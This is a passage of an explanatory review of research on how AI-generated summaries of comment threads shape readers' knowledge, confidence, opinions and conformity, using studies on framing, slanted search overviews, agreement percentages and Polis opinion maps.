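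Readers may also forget which points came from commenters and which came from the summary. In a related study of writing, *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) found that people misremember which ideas and texts they produced with AI and which without. Confusing a summary with a thread is a different mistake, but it could matter when someone quotes "what people were saying" a week later.

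### Knowing the facts but explaining them poorly

Even an accurate summary may leave people with shallower knowledge than putting the information together themselves. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, tested this in seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People used either an AI chatbot or a web search to learn about a topic, then wrote advice about it for a friend. They could take as long as they liked and ask the chatbot unlimited follow-up questions.

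People who had used the chatbot put less effort into their advice, wrote less, included fewer facts and gave more generic recommendations, according to Melumad's *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, an article for general readers. A separate group of readers, who did not know which tool each writer had used, found the chatbot users' advice less informative and less helpful.

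In some of the experiments, the researchers gave both groups identical sets of facts and the pattern remained, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow*. Worse information from the chatbot is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Melumad and Yun argue that the format itself makes the difference, because a finished summary lets readers skip the work of opening links, comparing them and deciding how they fit together.

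These experiments measured something different from the history experiments, so both results can be true even though they seem contradictory. Karell and colleagues gave everyone a finished text and tested whether they could answer specific questions about it. Melumad and Yun looked at what people could write in their own words, and their comparison group had pieced the topic together themselves. After reading a summary of the cannabis thread, the same person might correctly answer that alcohol kills 74,000 people a year in Germany, but write only a vague paragraph about why this matters for legalization.

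How far the finding applies to threads depends on what people would do without a summary. Someone who reads all 40 comments has to work out which ones answer each other and which repeat a point, much as they would when comparing search results. A summary that replaces this work could leave them with shallower knowledge. But someone who would only have skimmed the top three comments would not have done the work anyway, so even a shallow overview may be an improvement.

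Research on education is more favourable to AI as a whole. *The calculator analogy*, an article on how to use language models well, cites four large meta-analyses from 2025, which combine many earlier studies. In all four, using language models was generally associated with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. But students also use these models for other things, such as practising and getting feedback, so the meta-analyses are weak evidence about the effects of a summary at the top of a comment section.

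### The illusion of knowing

People cannot check directly how well they have understood a text, so they rely partly on how easy it was to read, which psychologists call processing fluency. Fluency is a reasonable guide when it comes from grasping the subject, but not when the writer has left out the difficult parts. Readers have an illusion of knowing when fluency raises their confidence more than their knowledge.

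Suppose a summary of the cannabis thread included the sentence "Commenters disagree about whether legal sales would shrink the black market." The sentence is quick and easy to read, but a reader who tried to explain how legal sales might shrink the black market, or why they might not, could find that they couldn't. Someone who had read a long exchange about taxes and street prices would probably feel less sure of the answer but be able to explain the problem better.

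To detect the illusion, researchers have to measure confidence and knowledge in the same people. Peters and Ziegele did this, and their overall results do not show it. Having a summary raised test scores by 0.31 standard deviations and subjective knowledge by 0.24, so confidence did not rise more than knowledge.

The results for each type of summary are less reassuring. People with an argument summary felt about as well informed as people with a fact summary (averages of 4.20 and 4.15) but got 0.66 fewer answers right. Compared with having no summary, the argument summary raised confidence by about a third of a standard deviation and test scores by only about a sixth. This could be the illusion of knowing, or these people may have learned arguments and felt better informed for good reason, but the test covered only facts.

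The experiments by Melumad and Yun suggest the opposite. People who had used a chatbot knew less, judging by their advice, but they also felt they had learned less. Perhaps searching gives people a sense of having learned something, and those who skip it notice the difference. If so, a summary may be most likely to cause overconfidence in people who were never going to read the thread, since they wouldn't compare it with the effort of reading.

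Other studies of chatbots and learning show that people's reports of their own experience can be a poor guide to how much they learned. *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, an article on AI in higher education, describes an experiment in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported greater mental engagement but did worse on a test than students who used traditional methods. In another experiment, people doing research with ChatGPT reported less mental effort than people using a search engine, who appeared to explore the subject in more depth. A platform that only asks users whether a summary was helpful could miss that they learned less from it.

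Feeling informed seems to influence who comments, even when the feeling is mistaken. In the cannabis experiment, having a summary raised people's willingness to comment from about 2.2 to 2.7 on a scale from 0 to 10. Among people in the same condition, willingness to comment was 0.92 points higher for each additional point of subjective knowledge, but it had no clear relationship with test scores. The researchers did not assign people to feel informed, so some of this link may reflect that confident people like to comment.

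Summaries might therefore encourage people to join a discussion they understand less well than they think. There was no sign that this made the comments worse. People who felt better informed wrote slightly better comments, judged by their reasoning, civility, engagement with other commenters and personal expression, and so did people who had seen a summary. But participants could see the whole page again while they wrote, including any summary, so some may have drawn on the text in front of them rather than on anything they had learned.

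## Do a summary's slant, wording and position change opinions on the issue?

A summary that stresses one side can move readers' opinions towards that side, at least for the next few minutes. The shifts are mostly small, and the evidence comes from search pages, history texts and product reviews rather than comment threads. The cannabis experiment by Peters and Ziegele used a real set of comments, but it recorded opinions only before people read the page, so it could not measure whether they changed.

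### Two ways to frame the same thread

Researchers distinguish two kinds of framing, as Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) explain in *When AI Rewrites the News*. Equivalency framing presents the same facts in more positive or more negative terms, while emphasis framing changes which considerations seem to matter. *Framing Matters* (2026) traces the study of such effects to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People often decide differently when logically equivalent choices are worded differently.

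A summary of the Market Street thread could use either kind.

| | Kinder to the closure | Harsher on the closure |
|---|---|---|
| Same facts, different words | "Eighteen commenters want to open Market Street to pedestrians at weekends. Fourteen want to keep the cars." | "Eighteen commenters want to shut Market Street to drivers at weekends. Fourteen want to keep it open." |
| Same thread, different reasons stressed | "Commenters expect busier cafés and safer streets for children, though some worry about access." | "Commenters worry about shops that depend on drivers and people who cannot walk to the pharmacy, though some expect busier cafés." |

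All four versions accurately reflect the thread. A reader who prefers the closure when it is called "opening the street to pedestrians" has responded only to the wording. But a change of opinion after emphasis framing isn't necessarily a mistake, because someone who turns against the closure after reading about the pharmacy may have learned of a good reason to oppose it.

### What people read first

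Position could strengthen either kind of framing through anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information received when making a judgement. It could also do so through the primacy effect, in which people remember what came first better and give it more weight. Someone who reads about the pharmacy in a summary and then reads forty comments might notice every remark about access and skim the ones about cafés. Or they might form a view from the summary and adjust it too little as they read on.

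Both explanations apply only if people keep reading after the summary. Pew Research Center found that Google users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits. Google may show summaries mainly for questions that need no further reading, so the summaries may not have caused the whole difference. Still, anchoring cannot explain how a summary affects someone who reads nothing after it.

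### One-sided summaries of raw milk and fluoride

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested slant and position together. In the experiment, 2,004 US adults each saw a mock search page on one of four disputed health topics: raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic listed the same twelve results in random order. Four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral, such as an explanation of pasteurization.

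About 400 people saw only the results. The rest also saw an "AI Overview" of about 100 words, either above the results or in the middle of them. The researchers had told GPT-4o to base the overview on the results but stress only the benefits or only the harms. For example, the benefit summary for raw milk described helpful bacteria and protection against childhood allergies, while the harm summary described *E. coli*, kidney failure and bird flu.

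Participants then rated the topic on scales from bad to good, harmful to beneficial and foolish to wise. They also reported what they intended to do and whether they supported a related policy.

| Average score (1 to 6) | Benefit summary | No summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the topic | 3.81 | 3.43 | 3.05 |
| Intended behaviour | 3.59 | 3.45 | 3.10 |
| Policy support | 2.25 | 2.18 | 1.84 |

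Attitudes moved about a quarter of a standard deviation in each direction, so the average person who saw a benefit summary was more favourable than about 60% of those who saw no summary.

Only the harm summaries clearly changed intentions and policy support, and the small rises after benefit summaries could be chance. However, a direct comparison found no significant difference in strength between the two slants on any of the three measures, so these results do not establish that warnings persuade better than praise. The paper describes the policy scale as measuring support for restrictions, yet treats lower scores after harm summaries as agreement with the summary, so the researchers presumably reversed the scale before calculating the averages.

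The attitude scores for the two slants were equally far from the score without a summary, one above it and one below. So adding a summary did not in itself make people more or less favourable, and the direction of the change depended entirely on the slant. But no group saw a balanced summary, so the experiment measures the effect of slant and not of summarizing in general. A summary that gave benefits and harms equal space might have left opinions unchanged, made people more moderate, or made them more certain of what they already thought.

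According to Xu and colleagues, the summaries contained only information already in the search results, and people spent about as long on the page with a summary as without one. This suggests that repeating and highlighting one side's points was enough to shift opinions, even with the other side's points on the same page. However, some participants may have read little besides the summary, and so seen little of the other side's points.

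The summary's position affected attitudes less than its slant did. A summary in the middle of the page moved attitudes by about 0.3 points. Moving it to the top made attitudes another 0.15 points more favourable for benefit summaries and another 0.25 points less favourable for harm summaries. Only the difference for harm summaries was significant by itself. The two differences were significant in a combined test, but the researchers adopted that test after preregistering a different analysis. Position made no clear difference to intentions or policy support.

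The position effect is too large to come only from more people noticing a summary at the top. About 78% of people with a summary at the top reported noticing and reading it, compared with 73% of those with one in the middle. Even if reading a summary moved attitudes by half a point, an extra 5% of people reading it would raise the average effect by less than 0.03 points. Anchoring is a plausible explanation, but people may also have read the summary more carefully when it came first.

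### The same strike, told four ways

The search summaries were one-sided because the researchers had asked for that. An operator would normally ask for a neutral summary, but the model may still slant it. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, compared the effects of a deliberate slant with those of a neutral request, using the Seattle strike and the student protests from the research on memory.

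Each of the 1,912 participants read accurate accounts of both events, either taken from Wikipedia or written by GPT-4o in response to a neutral request, with a liberal slant or with a conservative slant. They then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

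| Version | Average opinion (1 to 5) | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| AI, neutral request | 3.57 | +0.14 |
| AI, liberal slant | 3.67 | +0.28 |
| AI, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The effect of the neutral request is the most relevant to a platform's default summaries, but it is also the least certain. It was statistically significant across all participants but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. Effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis found moderate evidence that there was no effect within each group.

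The experiment had no group that read nothing, so even a reliable result would only show a difference between two texts. GPT-4o's text may have leaned left, Wikipedia's may have leaned right, or both may be true. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o also tended to produce liberal framing for a wide range of similar events, which suggests the difference came from GPT-4o. Newer models may lean differently.

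The two deliberately slanted versions give clearer evidence of a framing effect. Their readers ended up 0.31 points apart, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations, although both groups had read accurate accounts of the same events. This comparison is similar to one between two faithful summaries of the same thread.

A summarizer can also remove slant. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries of news articles made by tools in three web browsers. The articles came from fifteen outlets, five each from the left, the centre and the right. The summaries tended to be less politically biased and less negative than the articles. This is usually an improvement for a news article, but it may not be for a thread, because a calm summary of a furious argument about parking leaves out how angry people were.

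### Reviews that came out better than they went in

The search and history experiments changed the framing but not the facts. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) measured how often summaries change the tone of their source. They had language models summarize product reviews and news interviews, then used another model to label each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from its source's in 26% of cases, averaged across the models they tested.

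An earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, breaks down the results for four older models. The most common change in product reviews was from positive to neutral, and only about 4% of review summaries became positive when the original had been neutral or negative. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* describes the models as leaning positive, but these figures suggest the opposite.

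Some of the apparent changes may be labelling errors. In a check on 500 reviews, the labelling model matched the customer's star rating 92% of the time. If its errors on reviews and on summaries were independent, they would make about 15% of pairs appear to change. The share caused by errors is probably lower, because a review that is hard to label will often have a summary that is hard to label too.

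Other changes may be fair editing. One customer called a tablet "fun" and "useful", then complained at length about its storage and returned it. The labelling model classified the review as neutral and its summary as negative. A negative summary seems about right for somebody deciding whether to buy the tablet, since the customer sent it back. An anonymous peer reviewer raised the same general objection and pointed out that the study had no human summaries for comparison. Alessa and colleagues replied that a summary of a review should keep the original writer's judgement, and that companies need to know how much models alter it, whether or not people would do better.

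To find out whether such changes affect decisions, the researchers asked 70 people about products such as headsets and radios. Those who read AI summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. This 32-percentage-point gap means summary readers were about 60% more likely to say they would buy, although the paper's abstract says "32% more likely". People would also pay 4.5% more for the same product after reading a summary.

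This effect is far larger than those in the other two experiments, but the summaries were not typical. The researchers deliberately chose summaries with "extreme framing changes" that had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*. If 4% of summaries turn positive and each of these raises purchases by 32 points, summarizing every review would raise purchases by about 1.3 points on average. This estimate does not subtract the effect of the more numerous summaries that make praise lukewarm.

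The result also concerns accuracy more than framing. Someone who orders a kettle because the summary hid the reviewer's complaints has reasoned sensibly from a false account of the reviewer's opinion. The experiment shows that readers act on a summary's errors of tone, so the Weibo summaries, which scored far more positively than their posts, could influence readers if the difference in scores reflects a real distortion.

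### Who is most easily moved

People seem easier to influence on subjects they know little about. In the search experiment, benefit summaries shifted attitudes more among participants who said they were less familiar with the topic, while harm summaries shifted attitudes about equally at all levels of familiarity. However, participants rated their familiarity after seeing the page, so the summary may have influenced their ratings. For example, someone who had just learned something surprising about raw milk might have realized how little they knew and given a lower rating.

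Shu and colleagues deliberately chose obscure events. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Daniel Karell, one of the researchers, expected that better-known events, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, would have shown no effect. Many people already have firm views on those events. By the same reasoning, a summary about closing Market Street would influence someone who moved to town last month more than a shopkeeper who has fought the idea for ten years.

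The effect also depended on readers' existing politics. The liberal accounts of the strike and the protests moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, but the conservative accounts had a significant effect only on conservatives. Resistance to a disliked slant doesn't explain this well, because the liberal accounts moved conservatives too. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o may have written less persuasively when its instructions went against its own political lean.

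In the search experiment, people who trusted AI more also tended to shift further in their attitudes and intentions after benefit summaries, and in their intentions and policy support after harm summaries. But participants answered the trust question, like the familiarity question, after seeing the page. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025) found a weak link between prior knowledge of AI and being influenced slightly less by biased models.

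There is little sign that telling readers AI wrote a summary reduces its influence on them. The search summaries changed opinions even though they were headed "AI Overview". In a study by Khatiwada and colleagues, about 180 people in the United States read political news that language models had rewritten in neutral or extreme language and with balanced or one-sided framing. People found the articles slightly more trustworthy when they were told a model had been involved. The disclosure came with the original article, so being able to compare the two versions may have reassured people more than the label did.

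The study did not test whether disclosure made the articles less persuasive. A label might even make them more persuasive if it increases trust and people who trust AI are easier to persuade. That is speculative, but a platform should not assume that a small "AI-generated" tag will offset a slanted summary.

A platform also cannot rely on readers to notice the slant. Participants trusted the benefit and harm versions of the search summaries about equally, and rated the harm versions as slightly more useful. Those summaries used the sober style of a reference work. In the rewritten news, extreme language lowered trust and made even balanced articles seem biased.

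### Does the change last?

There is good reason to doubt that one summary has a lasting effect on opinions. Karell told Dolan that he had thought there was a good chance of finding no effect, and he called the effects modest. Half the participants in the search experiment finished the study in under five minutes, so the researchers measured opinions almost immediately after participants read the page. The history experiment also asked for opinions right after each text, so neither experiment shows whether the difference lasted until the next day.

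An experiment also removes much of the information that would normally compete with a summary. A resident who reads about Market Street online will hear about it again from neighbours and the local paper. Khatiwada and colleagues cite earlier research in which competing or balanced presentations weakened the effect of a single frame. A sceptic could add that rating raw milk half a point lower on a questionnaire has no consequences for the reader, and that refusing a glass from a friend would be better evidence of a changed mind.

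The main reply is that people read many summaries. Karell suggested that small effects might accumulate over many uses of a chatbot, but said that further research would have to establish this. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* gives some support, because people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased. However, those people were making judgements alongside an AI, which is rather different from reading a summary above some comments.

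The effects of slanted summaries probably accumulate only if the slants favour the same side. If one summary favours cyclists and the next favours drivers, their influences should roughly cancel over a year of reading, whereas a model that favours drivers in every thread about transport would keep pushing readers in one direction. A small, consistent slant could therefore matter more than an occasional large error, and it would be harder to spot in any single summary.

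Small shifts can also matter when opinion is closely divided. The gap between the neutral AI account and Wikipedia was 0.14 standard deviations. Suppose a town is evenly split on an issue before a vote, and opinions follow a normal distribution. If everyone shifted by that amount in the same direction, the split would become about 56 to 44. The effect on a real vote would depend on how many people read the summary, how much each of them responded, and whether the shift lasted until the vote.

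### What changes when a summary reports many voices

The search experiment is the closest of the three to a thread with a summary on top, because the page showed a short AI text and a mixture of opposing claims. The balanced material did not cancel out a slanted summary, so leaving all of a thread's comments visible does not fully address worries about a summary's slant. But the mock search results were short extracts that people could not click on. In a thread, a commenter may reply at length to the exact point the summary stressed, and that could have more effect than a search result.

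The size of the effect is less likely to carry over to ordinary summaries, because the researchers told the model to ignore one side completely, while a competent summary of a divided thread will normally mention both. The shift of a quarter of a standard deviation better indicates what happens when a summarizer drops one side. Summaries that mention both sides can still differ in which side comes first and how much space each gets, as in the Market Street table, but the search experiment did not test those differences.

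Reporting what people think also gives a writer more ways to frame their views. "Commenters point out that cafés would gain customers" suggests that the commenters are right, "commenters claim" casts doubt on them, and "commenters insist" makes them sound stubborn. The thread rarely determines which verb is correct. A summarizer that used "point out" for one side and "claim" for the other would be slanted even if it included every argument and got every number right, and a check that only counted arguments would not detect the slant.

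Attribution might also make a summary less persuasive. The search summaries stated claims as fact, for example that raw milk "retains its full nutritional profile". A thread summary would more likely attribute this to some of the commenters, and a reader who thinks little of commenters can discount it. But "many commenters worry about the pharmacy" gives the reader a reason and indicates that the reason is popular. If the reader then turns against the closure, either the reason or its popularity could be responsible, and an experiment that changes both at once cannot separate their effects.

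## Do readers follow the majority that a summary reports?

An agreement percentage can separate a reason's popularity from the reason itself, because "70% agree" shows readers how common a view is without giving an argument for it. *Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026), the most direct experiment on discussion threads, found that such percentages move people towards the majority. In the experiment, 144 people read simulated online discussions of political topics. It tested two kinds of AI summary, one that showed agreement as percentages and one written as a narrative.

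Seeing the agreement display made readers conform to the majority more than reading the comments alone did. The narrative summaries, in contrast, made polarised threads seem more balanced than they were, and people changed their opinions less.

According to CHI 2026 map's *Narratives and Perspectives*, an automated review of the paper, the participants came from the United States and the six threads imitated Reddit. GPT-4.5 wrote the comments, which took strong, one-sided positions for or against the topic in a civil or toxic tone. Participants saw the summary first and then had a fixed time to read.

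The researchers generated the comments so they could control what the commenters argued and how rudely, but real threads also contain jokes, irony and people who change the subject. The fixed reading time is even less realistic, because many visitors would normally stop at the summary. Someone who sees only the percentage has no arguments to weigh against it, so it might influence them more than it influenced the participants, or they might scroll past it. With only six threads, the results could also depend on the chosen topics, however many people read each one. A single session can't show whether the new opinions lasted, or whether people who see percentages every day learn to ignore them.

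The tone of the thread had a significant effect on participants' willingness to join the discussion, but the summaries did not. By contrast, *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* reports experiments in which people engaged less with threads after seeing summaries. Both results could be right if summaries mainly lead people to leave a thread sooner, which a fixed reading time would prevent.

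### How 70% can look like 60% or 84%

The two displays probably have opposite effects because they change perceived opinion in opposite directions. Suppose 40 people comment on whether closing Market Street would push traffic into the side streets, and 28 say yes while 12 say no. Someone who reads the thread without counting will have only a rough sense that more people said yes. An agreement display replaces that impression with "70% say yes".

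A narrative summary might read: "Many commenters expect more traffic in the side streets, while others think drivers will avoid the centre altogether." This is accurate, but it gives each side one clause, so a reader could easily conclude that the thread was evenly split.

Trying to be fair can create this false balance. In the library summary, equal coverage gave most of the space to the four opponents of Sunday opening. Adding the number of people on each side would correct the false impression, but it would also give readers the kind of figure that increased conformity in the experiment.

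*Response-Aware Coarse-Graining in Summary-Mediated Opinion Dynamics* (Araújo, 2026) gives formulas for the two effects. Let *q* be the true share of commenters on one side. A narrative summary that blurs the majority makes this share look like ½ + *c*(*q* − ½), where *c* is less than 1. With *c* at 0.5, a true 70% looks like 60%. An agreement display that sharpens the majority raises the odds to a power *a* greater than 1. With *a* at 2, odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9, and 70% looks like 84%. Both formulas leave an even split at 50%, so neither display should have much effect of this kind on a balanced thread.

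Araújo's model is a simplification and does not use data from actual readers. People who see "70%" may not come to believe 84%, since the correct figure is on the page. The display may instead correct people who would otherwise have guessed 60%, in which case they conform more because they have a more accurate picture of the thread. Or readers may already have the right figure in mind and give it more weight when it appears above the comments.

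Narrative summaries don't always obscure the majority opinion. Araújo cites research by Lei and colleagues in which several automatic summarizers exaggerated the prevailing opinion and under-represented minority positions.

If a narrative summary does hide a majority, it can influence readers by keeping them close to their original opinions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers start at 50 on a 100-point scale of support for a policy. Those who read only the comments move to 60, those who also see a percentage move to 65, and those who also see a narrative summary move to 53. Compared with reading the comments alone, the narrative summary changed readers' final opinions by 7 points and the percentage changed them by 5. A researcher who only compared opinions before and after reading would probably call the narrative summary safer, because that group moved least.

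### Moving away from the majority

A summary could even reverse the direction in which a reader's opinion moves. In Araújo's model, people move towards opinions close to their own, ignore more distant ones, and move away from very distant ones. In one simulation, where opinions run from −1 to 1, attraction stops at a distance of 0.6 and repulsion starts at 0.9. A reader at −0.5 who meets opponents at 0.5 is 1 point away from them, so the reader moves further away. If a summary merges both camps into a middle position at 0, the same reader is 0.5 points away and moves towards it. Araújo treats repulsion as a hypothesis, not as a general fact about people.

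Some evidence suggests that people resist majorities in real conversations. *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (2026) examined Reddit discussions of everyday dilemmas and compared the judgements people made before and after seeing the majority's. Later commenters tended to keep the majority's broadly positive or negative direction but depart from its exact position. They also used more persuasive language. A 2025 preprint of the study raises the possible explanation that people feel less inhibited online.

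This seems to contradict what Govers and colleagues found, but the Reddit study could only examine people who posted. Once a majority has formed, people who disagree with it have more reason to comment than those who agree. Later comments could therefore diverge from the majority even if most silent readers had moved towards it. In their experiment, Govers and colleagues also measured the opinions of people who might never have commented.

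### Learning from others or fitting in

People can follow a majority because they think it knows something, which psychologists call informational influence, or because they want to fit in, which they call normative influence. Someone new to town might see that 28 of 40 commenters expect more traffic and conclude that the commenters know the streets better. A long-standing resident might privately disagree but go along to avoid an argument with the neighbours. The distinction goes back to a 1955 study by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, which research on online discussion still cites, for example *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026).

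In an anonymous questionnaire, the newcomer should still say they expect more traffic, but the resident has no reason to keep pretending. Comparing private and public answers can therefore help separate the two motives.

Participants have little to gain by fitting in with a simulated thread, because its commenters can't approve or disapprove of them. But people can feel social pressure even from software. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants received advice from several AI systems at once. They relied most on the AI majority in a task about income, where they were more likely to consider the AI knowledgeable. This suggests that they were trying to learn from it. In some tasks, people who reported more social pressure also relied more on the majority. The researchers concluded that both the desire to learn and social pressure were involved. The tasks had correct answers, but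 many political questions don't, so the desire to learn may explain less of the conformity in political threads.

Comments can also change opinions when there is hardly any majority to follow. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (Donati and Song, 2026) reports two experiments with posts for Color of Change, a US racial justice organization. In a field experiment that reached about a million Facebook users, the posts appeared with no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments, or one of each. A survey experiment with a similar design measured attitudes. Opposing comments made people's attitudes less progressive and reduced donations to the organization by 7.2%, with no significant difference between Republicans and Democrats.

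Two comments are very weak evidence of what other people think. Donati and Song mainly explain their results by salience, or how strongly something attracts attention. In their account, a comment that contradicts a post surprises readers, so they pay more attention to it and less to the post, and the comment influences their opinion more. Donati and Song also discuss other explanations, such as readers learning about prevailing norms. A large percentage above a thread might attract attention in the same way, so some of the movement that Govers and colleagues observed may not have been conformity in the strict sense.

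Asking readers why they changed their minds may not reveal how much a summary influenced them. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people formed opinions of products from user reviews and AI summaries. They said they preferred the user reviews, but often underestimated how much the AI summaries had influenced them.

Clicks are also a poor guide to agreement. On Facebook, opposing comments increased visits to the organization's website by 15% and reactions, comments and shares by about 43%. Someone who counted only these responses could have concluded that the opposing comments helped the organization, even though similar comments reduced donations in the survey.

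### What a 70% majority is worth as evidence

Following a majority can be reasonable when a question has a right answer, such as whether traffic would move into the side streets, even if nobody knows the answer yet. Suppose each of the forty commenters independently reaches a conclusion and has a 55% chance of being right. Before reading the thread, a reader considers yes and no equally likely.

A commenter is 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, times as likely to say yes if the right answer is yes as if it is no. Each "yes" therefore multiplies the odds of yes by that ratio, and each "no" divides them by it. The 12 noes cancel 12 of the 28 yeses, leaving a lead of 16. The odds in favour of the majority are that ratio to the 16th power, or about 25 to 1, which is strong evidence even though each of the 40 commenters is only slightly reliable.

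Now suppose most of the commenters are repeating what they read in a few places, so that their forty comments contain only as much information as four independent ones. A 70% split among four is 2.8 to 1.2, a lead of 1.6, and the odds fall to about 1.4 to 1. A whole-number split of three to one gives almost the same odds, 1.5 to 1.

An agreement display could show "70%" in every one of these cases:

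| Comments behind the 70% | Lead of the majority | Odds that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 40 comments, worth 4 independent ones | 1.6 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 10 independent comments | 4 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 40 independent comments | 16 | 25 to 1 |
| 100 independent comments | 40 | About 3,000 to 1 |

If commenters are independent and equally reliable, the strength of the evidence depends on the size of the majority's lead, not on its percentage. A vote of 58 to 42 is as informative as one of 28 to 12 because the lead is 16 votes in both, although a display would show 58% for one and 70% for the other. A percentage alone gives readers the share of people who hold an opinion but not the number. Experiments on social influence typically vary both, according to *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread.

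The last row also shows how much the result depends on the voters judging independently. A 70 to 30 vote among a hundred strangers, each barely more accurate than a coin toss, shouldn't make anyone 3,000 to 1 confident about traffic. If the result seems absurd, that is probably because we don't believe a hundred people in a comment section would make up their minds separately.

People's own accounts support that doubt. Most participants in *Silence and Noise* (2026), a study of self-censorship on social media, said they had experienced conformity when sharing opinions there but found it hard to detect in others. As one put it, "If someone is moderating their opinion, I wouldn't really know it." An AI that counts comments has the same problem, because a commenter who gave in to the first ten replies looks the same as one who had studied the traffic data. Grouping near-identical comments before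 counting would identify some copying, but it could also merge comments from people who had reached the same conclusion separately.

A summary can make commenters less independent. If it reports that 70% of the first forty comments favor one side, and the next forty people see that figure before they write, some of their agreement will come from having seen it. The new total may look like stronger evidence even though the later comments add very little.

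Visible votes could also make people check claims less carefully. *When Visibility Outpaces Verification* (2026) measured how long signs of verification took to appear in Reddit threads about AI agents. The researchers suggest that people may treat a high score as a sign of credibility and so take longer to look for evidence. The study only measured an association, so high-scoring threads may have differed in other ways. But if votes do discourage checking, a popular mistake could gain many more supporters before anyone questions it.

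The calculation also assumes that commenters are right more often than not. If each had a 45% chance of being right, perhaps because they had all believed the same misleading article, the 28 to 12 vote would be 25 to 1 evidence that the majority was wrong. A reader therefore needs some reason to think that these commenters know about the subject.

How far readers should follow the majority also depends on what they already know. Suppose a traffic engineer, who is right about such questions 90% of the time, has studied the plan and concluded, with odds of 9 to 1, that it will bring no extra traffic. If forty independent commenters disagreed, their combined opinion, at 25 to 1, would still outweigh hers, leaving odds of nearly 3 to 1 in their favour. If they were worth only four independent voices, she should keep her view, with odds of about 6.5 to 1 that she is right. Whether the same "70%"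 should change her mind therefore depends on how many independent voices it represents, which she can't tell from the display.

This arithmetic does not apply to whether quieter streets are worth a longer drive. Two residents can agree about every effect on traffic and still disagree on that question. Being in the minority may give one of them a reason to accept the council's decision or to listen more carefully to the other side, but it does not show that their priorities are mistaken.

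### Forty commenters and ten thousand residents

A reader may also take the percentage as a measure of public opinion, although commenters are not a random sample of the public. Many people could make this mistake, since 86% of US adults surveyed by Donati and Song said they read social media comments at least sometimes.

Suppose the town has 10,000 adults, of whom 4,000 expect more traffic in the side streets and 6,000 do not. Worried people have more reason to write, so 0.7% of them comment, compared with 0.2% of the others. That gives 28 comments from worried people and 12 from the others. The display correctly shows that 70% of commenters expect more traffic, although 40% of the town's adults do.

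Donati and Song first collected comments by showing the racial justice posts to about 135,000 Facebook users. People in conservative areas commented at higher rates than people in progressive areas, but used one-click reactions such as "like" less often. A count of comments would therefore have weighted the two kinds of area differently from a count of reactions, and neither would have included people who read the posts without responding.

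With wording such as "28 of the 40 people who commented", readers would at least know how many people the figure represents and be less inclined to apply it to the whole town. They still would not know who stayed silent. A resident who expects no extra traffic could still conclude that most neighbours disagree and decide not to comment, which would make the next count even less representative.

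## Does sorting opinions into groups broaden a reader's view?

A figure such as "70% agree" gives only the size of a majority, while opinion clustering can also show what else its members agree or disagree about. This might broaden a reader's view, for example by showing that people for and against a road closure both want better access to the pharmacy. Or the reader might learn only that the town is divided into two camps, and side with one of them. There is some evidence for both effects, but researchers have mostly measured opinions and feelings, and have rarely tested whether readers can explain more points of view than before.

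### How Polis turns votes into a map

Polis is open-source software, best known for its use in Taiwan, that groups people by how they vote on one another's statements. Participants see one short statement at a time and can agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements but cannot reply to others'. Its developers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, explain in *Polis* (2021) that the software does not analyse the wording of statements, so it works in any language. In an ordinary comment section, a language model has to infer from the text who would agree with whom.

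An invented example, far smaller than a real conversation, shows the steps. Six residents vote on four statements about Market Street.

| | Close it at weekends | Shops will suffer | Disabled drivers need access | Move the bus stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Agree | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| Ben | Agree | Disagree | Agree | Pass |
| Cleo | Agree | Pass | Agree | Agree |
| Dev | Disagree | Agree | Agree | Agree |
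| Eve | Disagree | Agree | Agree | Not seen |
| Finn | Disagree | Agree | Agree | Pass |

Polis codes "agree" as 1, "disagree" as −1 and "pass" as 0. Eve has not seen the last statement, so the software fills in her missing vote with the average of the other five, 0.6.

Next, principal component analysis finds the combinations of statements on which people differ most. Here, people who want the closure mostly don't expect shops to suffer, so one left-to-right line can represent both columns fairly well. Polis uses the two strongest combinations as the axes of a map, on which people who vote alike appear close together. According to the University of Melbourne's *The Polis visualisation*, the axes do not represent any particular statement.

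The column about disabled drivers has no effect on the map. The analysis first subtracts each column's average, which leaves only zeros in this column because everyone agreed. The map therefore shows only what divides people, so Polis has to look for common ground separately.
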